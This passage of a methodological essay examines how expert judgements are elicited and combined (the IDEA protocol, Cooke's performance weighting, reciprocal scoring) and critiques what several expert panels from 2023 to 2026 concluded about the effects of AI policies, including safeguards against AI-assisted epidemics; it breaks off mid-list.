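When the question concerns a quantity, such as a number of attacks, the experts also state how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attacks, and they are 50% confident that the number is between 10 and 35. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives a range of 4 to 44. The expert can correct the new range in the second round if it looks wrong.

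In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.5 or less, and the outlier's answer was high enough to raise the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

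Discussion helps less when all the experts share a mistake. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and acknowledge that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate such models easily. Hemming and colleagues think that when nobody can check the final estimates, carefully designed test questions are the best way to find out whether experts have useful knowledge and can express it accurately.

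### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their scores on test questions. The researcher draws these from the same field as the questions of interest and asks them alongside. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the researcher does or soon will.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe one test question from a study of food poisoning. In 2016, inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella. How many were positive? (The answer is 200.)

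For each question, an expert gives three numbers. They think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across many questions.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. If there are N test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that landed in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have, the researcher calculates

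D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The researcher approximates this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close fit, while a score of 0.01 means a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse only one time in a hundred.

Experts could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so they also get an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, compared with spreading them evenly over all the plausible answers. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles this score.

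The researcher multiplies the two scores and sets the weights in proportion to the products. In this invented example, two experts have answered ten test questions about percentages. Expert A's 90% ranges run from 30 to 70, with a median of 50, and Expert B's run from 40 to 60, with the same median. (Real experts would give different ranges for each question.)

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
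| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

Half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one in ten should have. B's answers are twice as informative, but that doesn't make up for the poor calibration. If A then gives a 30% chance that a law will reduce attacks by more than half, and B gives 80%, the weighted estimate is about 32%, compared with 55% under equal weights. In the full method, the researcher also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to anyone below it.

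Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. In 12 of the 33, the weighted combination gave all the weight to a single expert. That may be the most accurate choice, but a government that convened ten experts on a disputed AI law would find it awkward to explain why it ignored nine of them.

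### Whether the weights improve the estimates

Weights usually perform well on the questions used to set them, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the combined estimates on the rest. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies with 530 experts, using about 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance-weighted estimates were slightly less well calibrated on the remaining questions, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but much more informative.

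The benefit was smaller for single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one:

- averaging the experts' medians;
- averaging their whole probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median;
- doing the same with performance weights.

Errors from the first method were typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with performance weights. Equal weights therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. Most of the reduction in error came from combining whole distributions, which requires no test questions.

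Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also give false confidence. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities. The IDEA protocol usually averages the range ends because it is simple, though Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against doing so.

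Earlier tests of performance weights gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke review work by Robert Clemen, who left out one test question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

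Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the researcher leaves out one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for the omitted toss then gives tails a 32% chance.

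That is a good reason to leave out more questions at once, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the large favourable reviews, and the main comparison scores results by the same combination of calibration and information that determines the weights. The test sets also often contain only two questions. In a study of ice sheets, the weights of seven experts swung between zero and 100% depending on which questions the researchers used. Even so, an analysis using a different measure found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of comparisons.

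There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If experts differed only by luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

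### Test questions for AI policies

Skill on test questions helps only if it carries over to the question of interest. The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better on a set of test questions, but not that they are better at anything else. The salmonella question is close to the subject of its study, since food poisoning experts routinely think about how common germs are in meat. But an AI researcher who can predict next year's benchmark scores may be unable to predict how a terrorist group would respond to a new law.

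Good test questions for an AI policy would ask about the effects of interventions, and the answers would have to come from measurements the experts haven't seen. For example:

- A company has added a filter to a model. By what percentage did the filter reduce the number of successful attempts to extract dangerous instructions in an unpublished trial?
- A regulator sends the same suspicious DNA order to 50 sellers before and after a screening rule. How many more refuse it the second time?
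- A country now requires AI companies to report serious incidents. What share of a known set of incidents did they report in the first year?
- Police restricted the sale of a chemical that bomb makers use. How much did the number of attacks with that chemical change over the next three years, compared with similar countries, and how much did attacks by other means change?

The last question is outside AI, but it tests whether an expert can predict how attackers adapt. A panel would need around ten or more such questions, and someone would have to pay for the measurements. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the ideal experiment that would answer the real question, because this often brings to mind similar unpublished experiments.

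These questions would test different skills, and the same expert may do well on one and badly on another. A researcher could therefore weight the experts separately for each part of the problem, such as how well a filter works, whether companies comply, and what attackers do next. But no set of test questions can show who is good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, because the method scores experts' ranges for measurable quantities, and nobody can measure whether a single event had a 1% probability.

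### How combining answers can create or erase an effect

Most studies of AI risk give every expert equal weight and report a median. When a researcher wants to know the effect of a policy, this simple approach can go badly wrong. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 10% |
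| B | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 75% |
| C | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 10% |

The group's median risk estimate falls from 4% without the policy to 1% with it, a reduction of 75%. But two of the three experts expect a reduction of only 10%, so the median expected reduction is also 10%. B's risk estimates are in the middle both with and without the policy, so the group medians are B's estimates, even though B expects a much larger reduction than the other two experts.

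The median can also hide an effect. If expert A expects the policy to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, B expects the risk to stay at 4%, and C expects a cut from 10% to 5%, the group median is 4% with or without the policy, even though two of the three experts think the policy halves the risk.

Researchers can also use the mean or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the latter, they convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds of all n experts together, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability. These are the results for the first three experts:

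| How the researcher combines the answers | Without | With | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 75% |
| Mean | 5% | 3.6% | 1.4 points | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.4 points | 41% |
| Median of each expert's own reduction | – | – | 1 point | 10% |

The same six numbers give relative reductions ranging from 10% to 75%, depending on the method used to combine them. The methods give different results when experts disagree about the policy's effect as well as the risk. If the experts all agreed on the relative reduction, the choice of method would hardly matter.

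One clear advantage of the mean is that the difference between the two means always equals the mean of the experts' own absolute reductions. It is also the right choice for a government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to know how much the policy lowers the probability of a catastrophe. But one very high estimate can dominate it, as in the first round of the starfish example.

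The geometric mean of odds gives less influence to high estimates and more to very low ones. When risks are small, the share of the risk that remains in the combined estimate is close to the geometric mean of the experts' own shares. The three experts think 90%, 25% and 90% of the risk would remain, and the geometric mean of those figures is 59%, which gives the 41% reduction in the table. But if one expert says the risk with the policy is exactly zero, the combined risk is zero, whatever the others think.

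Researchers should ask the same experts to estimate the risk both with and without the policy, calculate each expert's reduction before combining the estimates, and publish each expert's pair of estimates. If they publish only the two medians, readers cannot tell whether most experts think the policy works well or only the median expert does.

### Rewarding forecasters when nobody knows the answer

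In a forecasting tournament, the prize for accuracy encourages people to work hard and report what they believe. Organisers cannot offer such a prize for estimates of a policy's effect, because nobody will ever see the outcomes both with and without the policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and paying each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other group's median.

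If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and aim for the truth, your best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the one that people who cannot coordinate would naturally converge on.

But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever they choose, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, however, they have to do it too in order to match her answer. This solution assumes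 that everyone who works hard on the question reaches the same answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. One group could win a prize for forecasts close to the truth, a second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only through a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the random-draw group (−0.34). On a second measure, which covered the forecasters' whole range of uncertainty, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth.

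### The COVID-19 experiment

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to estimate the effects of policies. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two bundles of policies, with all else equal. Immediate adoption meant that the forecasters did not have to consider which events might lead a government to act. They worked alone for the first four days, then could see and discuss their own team's forecasts.

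The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be identical). They expected the largest reduction in deaths from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The median forecaster thought it would prevent 48,000 deaths. That is less than the 64,750 we get by adding the separate estimates for its parts, so the forecasters seem to have expected the measures' effects to overlap. The median forecaster thought a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would prevent no deaths in 2020.

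The vaccine prize is also a real example of an effect produced by how the researchers combined the answers. The median forecast was 285,000 deaths without the prize and 270,000 with it. A reader given only those numbers would think the forecasters expected the prize to save 15,000 lives.

Nobody can check most of these estimates, but Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. Some studies also found that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts were among the less effective measures. Others found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may explain the difference, but it also makes the later studies a poor test of the forecasts.

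The forecasts of deaths were easier to check, and they were too low. About 379,000 people died in 2020. For 2021, the group's median forecast was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The actual number passed 300,000 before the end of September. The estimates of lives saved were therefore probably too low as well.

### Agreement and accuracy

Critics can object that reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. A forecaster who knows something the other team has missed loses money by saying so. After the COVID-19 experiment, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they said the differences were small. Some thought the other team would be biased, and some thought they had information the other team lacked.

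Karger and colleagues reply that skilled forecasters have little reason to expect each other to be biased, and that large teams rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. They also cite the accuracy test, in which predicting the superforecasters worked almost as well as predicting the truth.

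These replies are convincing for oil prices and COVID-19 cases, where anyone can look up recent figures and good forecasters have learned from past mistakes. They are weaker for AI policies. If both teams read the same few reports about AI and bioweapons, they may agree because they have copied the same error. If 50 people all search in the same places, their chances of finding a piece of evidence are not independent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the problem is worse for policies because no outcome can settle the question.

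Some of the agreement in the COVID-19 experiment was also guaranteed. The best-ranked bundle included the stay-at-home order and the mask mandate, so any forecaster who thought that all its parts helped would rank it above either one alone. A high correlation between teams shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on who was in which team, but it doesn't show that the ranking is accurate.

### Fine particles and deaths

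Governments have used expert estimates of a policy's effect in official calculations. In 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was tightening its limits on fine particles, pollution specks less than 2.5 micrometres wide that can get deep into the lungs. Most of the financial benefit of such rules came from preventing early deaths, but scientists disagreed about how many deaths the particles caused.

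The agency's contractor interviewed 12 leading specialists. Each gave a probability distribution for the percentage by which adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. This is a causal question about a precise change, and the experts had to account for the possibility that the particles did not cause the deaths at all.

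The agency calculated the benefits of the new limits separately for each of the 12 experts instead of combining their answers. The results ranged from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion a year. The agency expected the limits to cost about $5 billion a year, so the benefits exceeded the costs whichever expert was right. Reporting all 12 results also showed how greatly the experts disagreed about the size of the benefit.

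The experts had to estimate only the share of deaths that each microgram of pollution accounts for. Air quality models predicted how much the limits would reduce pollution, and official records showed how many people died each year. If an expert thinks the share is 1%, then by that estimate, a rule that removes two micrograms in a region with 100,000 deaths a year would prevent about 2,000 of them.

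They also had decades of measurements. One study had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and compared death rates in more and less polluted places. Another had covered about half a million adults. There was even some evidence from policies. For example, researchers had compared deaths before and after Dublin banned the sale of smoky coal in 1990. Researchers could also draw test questions from the subject, and they had applied Cooke's method to fine particles in 2004 and 2005.

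Experts on AI-assisted epidemics have no such records of deaths under stronger and weaker safeguards, and no measurements of how the number of attacks varies with the amount of DNA screening. Unlike experts on particle pollution, they also have to predict what attackers will do when a safeguard blocks their first plan.

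## What expert panels have said about AI policies

In the fine-particle study, each specialist estimated the effect of one precisely defined change. Researchers have rarely asked AI experts for anything so specific. Five studies between 2023 and 2026 asked panels about AI policies, or about conditions that policies might change, and each asked a different question. Some of their results only appear to conflict, and others can be mistaken for estimates of a policy's effect.

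### A general effort against AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each result is based on ratings from 34 to 163 people.

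For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a catastrophe a 20% chance. The table shows the panel's mean for five of the risks. Saeri and colleagues rounded the figures for pragmatic mitigations to whole numbers, so the relative reductions, calculated here from their results, could be off by a few percentage points.

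| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

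"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, help develop weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. An AI model that helps a terrorist make a bioweapon could belong in both rows, so adding the two reductions together would be wrong.

The largest absolute reductions were for risks that started relatively high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that mitigations may work better against these risks, that some mitigations may already be under way, or that the larger risks may have had more room to fall, since an 8% risk can't fall by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish these explanations.

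The relative reductions help a little because they account for each risk's starting level. Four of the five lie between 39% and 47%. If the experts had expected mitigations to remove about 45% of every risk, the table would look much the same, apart from its last row. The fall of almost ten points for dangerous capabilities, compared with seven for power centralisation, is therefore weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are the easier risk to reduce. Experts who had no specific measure to consider may have used a rule of thumb, such as "a sensible effort would cut it nearly in half". Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check how many experts reduced every risk they rated by about the same share.

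Competitive dynamics, a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, fell by 58%. Part of that drop may come from the scenario itself, which assumes that organisations and governments make an effort to address AI risks. They would be reluctant to do so in the middle of a fierce race, so an expert could reasonably infer that the race had already eased, regardless of what the mitigations achieved.

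The scenario's wording also almost guarantees some success, since an effort that achieved nothing would not be "cost-effective". The average estimated severity of harm fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks, but this may show little more than that the experts accepted the premise.

The average is hard to use because, as Saeri and colleagues concede, the experts may have pictured different packages of policies. Suppose half the experts imagined voluntary testing by companies and expected it to remove 20% of a risk, while the other half imagined strict licensing and expected it to remove 70%. The average would be 45%, which neither group expected from the policy it imagined.

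The starting figure of 21.5% is also easy to misread because it covers more than deaths. MIT FutureTech's published scale covers ten kinds of harm, and experts had to use the highest level reached in any of them, so a global loss of privacy would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts see about a 20% chance of AI becoming dangerously capable with weapons or causing mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts gave no separate probability for deaths, so nobody can tell from their answers how much of the 21.5% involves mass killing, or whether the mitigations they imagined would prevent deaths or mostly prevent financial losses.

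The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other panelists came through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that experts may worry most about the risks they work on. If so, the estimated absolute reductions in risk are probably too large, even if the relative reductions are right.

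The study did not ask which mitigations work. Saeri and colleagues list this among its limitations and suggest a separate Delphi study on the subject. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists among its implications that "experts point to" the need for rules and enforcement to back up voluntary action by developers. The panel did rate AI developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing the risks, and some experts commented in favour of regulation, but the study did not ask them to compare enforced rules with voluntary ones. The recommendation may be sound, but it is the researchers' argument rather than a panel estimate.

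### Why audits did well in one study and badly in another

Two other studies asked about specific measures but collected ratings instead of probabilities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures drawn from a literature review. The experts rated how much they agreed that each measure would reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of society-wide harm, in four areas. They had to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well, and overseen by a competent authority.

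In all four areas of risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed with each of these three measures: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent outside audits of models before release, and risk assessment before release. Experts also included these measures most often when they chose a preferred combination, and each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a smaller Delphi study at RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They judged the desirability and feasibility of most categories to be uncertain, and became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. The most promising categories were incentives for finding and disclosing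 risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

A government that read only one of these studies would find a strong case either for requiring audits or for trying something else, even though the same expert could give both answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert thinks well-run audits would remove 30% of a risk but sees only a 5% chance that the US Congress will require them. The expert also thinks that rewards for disclosing risks would remove 10%, and sees a 60% chance that companies and states will set them up. The expert would rank audits first if told to assume that a competent authority is already enforcing them, but would rank disclosure rewards first if asked which measure is more promising in practice, because 60% of 10% is 6% and 5% of 30% is only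 1.5%.

Differing views on desirability can make the two rankings diverge further. An expert may believe that compulsory audits would make AI safer but oppose them because they would be expensive or give officials too much power over companies. Uuk and colleagues asked only about technical feasibility, and a technically feasible audit requirement could still have no chance of passing Congress.

The opposite results are probably due mainly to the difference between the questions, but other differences may have contributed. The RAND study covered only catastrophic harms, had a third as many experts, and took place in the weeks around a change of US president. Its experts also weren't optimistic that any of the 11 categories would lead developers to act in ways that made a catastrophe less likely, so their doubts went beyond politics. A researcher would have to ask the same people both questions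 to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

Disclosure measures did well in both studies. In one, experts rated incident reporting favorably when they assumed good enforcement. In the other, experts had to consider whether a measure was realistic, and they rated incentives to disclose risks favorably. These measures differ, since the first might legally require companies to report incidents and the second might reward them for looking for problems. Even so, a measure that does well under both conditions is more promising than one that does well under only one.

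Neither study shows how large the benefit would be, because the share of experts who agree that a measure works is not the share of the risk it removes. If every expert thinks a reporting rule would remove 2% of a risk, the rule gets 100% agreement. If half of them think licensing would remove 60% of the risk and the rest think it would do nothing, licensing gets 50% agreement, but its average expected reduction is 30%, fifteen times that of the reporting rule. A ranking by agreement therefore favours measures that almost everyone expects to help at least slightly.

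Judgements about feasibility also go out of date faster than judgements about effectiveness. The RAND panel thought the US government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. The panel may still be right, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. A government can evidently impose a strict measure without first passing a comprehensive law.

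The Forecasting Research Institute had finished a survey two days before that order. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, which illustrates why forecasts of whether a government will act need definitions as exact as forecasts of what its action will achieve.

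### Forecasts for specific policies

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collected probability estimates with and without specific policies in place at a two-day workshop in 2023. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy.

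Several questions concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to make further improvements. The participants considered AI agents that do this by improving their "wrappers", the software around a language model that lets it plan and act. They looked at two policies:

- **API restrictions** would prevent language models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends them requests.
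- **Export controls** would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release a language model openly if it was more powerful than a set level.

| Policies in force | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No API restrictions | – | 90% |
| API restrictions | 7% | 67% |
| At most one of the two policies | – | 90% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | 60% |

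The obvious reading is that API restrictions lower the chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms, and that export controls lower it by another seven points. If so, a campaign that raised the chance of API restrictions by ten percentage points would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Metaculus concludes that, for anyone who considers self-improving agents a significant worry, raising the chance of such a policy could have a high impact.

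But the figures also fit a very different reading. If there is a 7% chance of API restrictions and a 5% chance of both policies, then export controls are also in force in five out of every seven futures that have API restrictions. Let x be the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone. Then

67% = 5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × x

which makes x about 85%. On this reading, API restrictions alone lower the chance by only about five points, and adding export controls lowers it by another 25. Most of the apparent effect of the first policy comes from the second one, which usually accompanies it.

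Metaculus doesn't say whether the participants were imagining API restrictions alone or alongside the other policies a government would probably adopt. The calculation is also sensitive to small changes. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, x would be 76%. A government that wanted to adopt only one of these policies couldn't tell from the published figures which to choose.

The workshop also produced evidence that whether a policy is adopted depends on earlier events, which is why conditional forecasts can misstate the policy's effect. Participants estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the US would limit the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. If the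 chance of such a catastrophe were 20%, these estimates would imply that one happened in 43% of the futures with limits and 16% of those without.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". When five people answer, the median is one person's opinion, and replacing a single participant can change it. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median forecast was that four organisations would be at the forefront when transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) arrived, and the upper quartile was seven. Yet participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten would be at the forefront in 2030, rising to 68% if governments limited computing power. The two questions refer to different times, and different people may have answered them,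 but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

Self-improvement isn't a catastrophe, either. The participants gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030, so they evidently didn't expect an agent that improved its own wrapper to lead quickly to disaster. Metaculus also didn't publish a deadline for the self-improvement or a test of what would count. An agent that fixes a few lines of its own software is much less worrying than one that repeatedly makes itself more capable. Without a forecast of how often self-improvement leads to catastrophe, a government cannot work out how much a fall from 90% to 67% would reduce catastrophic risk.

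### Slow progress is not a policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

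The survey didn't ask what would happen if a government slowed AI down, so these figures don't show that doing so would reduce the risk by eight percentage points, or 80%. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but not why it can or can't do it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* adds that rapid progress would mean AI finishing years of research in days or weeks.

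Progress might be slow because the current methods stop working, because investors lose interest, because a war interrupts the supply of chips, or because a law holds companies back. The risk could be very different depending on the cause. If the methods stop working, dangerous AI may be impossible to build for decades. If a law is the only obstacle, companies in other countries can carry on, and companies that obey the law may catch up quickly once it lapses. But a law might also require safety tests that nobody would have carried out if progress had slowed for another reason. A law's effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap between the scenarios.

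A law is also unlikely to guarantee slow progress where rapid progress would otherwise be certain. Suppose it shifted ten percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one. Even if the speed of progress caused the entire eight-point difference in risk between the two scenarios, the law would reduce the risk by a tenth of that, or 0.8 percentage points.

The scenarios fix the pace of progress only until 2030, while the forecasts of risk run to 2100. AI could advance slowly until 2030 and then very fast, and the experts' 2% includes the risk after 2030. A policy that delayed powerful AI from 2030 to 2035 would put the world in the slow scenario but give people only five more years to adapt. In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society and policymakers less time to adapt. If they are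 right, the benefit of a delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

The Forecasting Research Institute writes only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. To estimate a policy's effect, it would have to ask a question such as "If a treaty that limits the computing power used to train any AI model takes effect on 1 January 2028, with everything before that date unchanged, what is the probability of a catastrophe by 2100?" It would also need to ask the same question about a world without the treaty.

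The survey's results are still useful to someone designing such a policy because they suggest that experts consider the pace of progress important. The median risk estimates for the two scenarios differ fivefold, but comparing two medians doesn't show how large a difference the typical expert expects. For another question, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by calculating each person's own ratio. It found that the median expert attributes about 67% of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Calculating the ratio between each expert's risk estimates for the two speeds of progress would show whether most experts expect a fivefold difference or disagree widely.

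### What the panels did not estimate

To decide whether a policy is worth adopting, a government needs the probability of a defined catastrophe with and without that policy. None of the five studies provides all of this.

| Study | Particular policy? | Probabilities with and without it? | Is the outcome a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | No, a general effort | Yes, for the general effort | Yes, but it includes financial loss and loss of privacy |
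| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, 27 measures | No, agreement that each measure works | Not always |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Only broad categories | No, ratings | Yes |
| Metaculus | Yes | Yes | No, self-improvement |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No, two speeds of progress | Only for the speeds | Yes |

The studies can't be combined to estimate how much compulsory audits would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. The 44% reduction from Saeri and colleagues can't be applied to the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% risk by 2100 to get a reduction of 4.4 percentage points, because the 10% refers to the deaths of more than 800 million people this century, while the 44% refers to a much milder kind of catastrophe within five years. The 44% is also for whatever package each expert had in mind, which may not have included audits. Uuk and colleagues' experts favoured audits, but no panel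 estimated the effect of audits on either kind of catastrophe.

Researchers can ask experts for all the missing parts at once if the question is narrow enough. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its study of AI-assisted epidemics, which named the safeguards and set a threshold for the number of deaths.

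## Forecasts of safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, and a laboratory test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) covers safeguards built into AI models and the screening of DNA orders. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities, and how much safeguards would then lower it.

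Most of the experts (78%) had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They considered 13 scenarios for what AI could do. In two of these, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The experts also forecast the risk in these two scenarios with safeguards in place:

- Leading AI models had to be proprietary, with closed weights (only the developer holds the files needed to run the model), and had to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules.
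- Major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

| Situation | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.3% is the unconditional forecast that the institute calls a baseline.

### How much of the risk the safeguards remove

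The two safeguards together lower the median from 1.25% to 0.4%. There are three ways to express this:

- Absolute reduction: 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points
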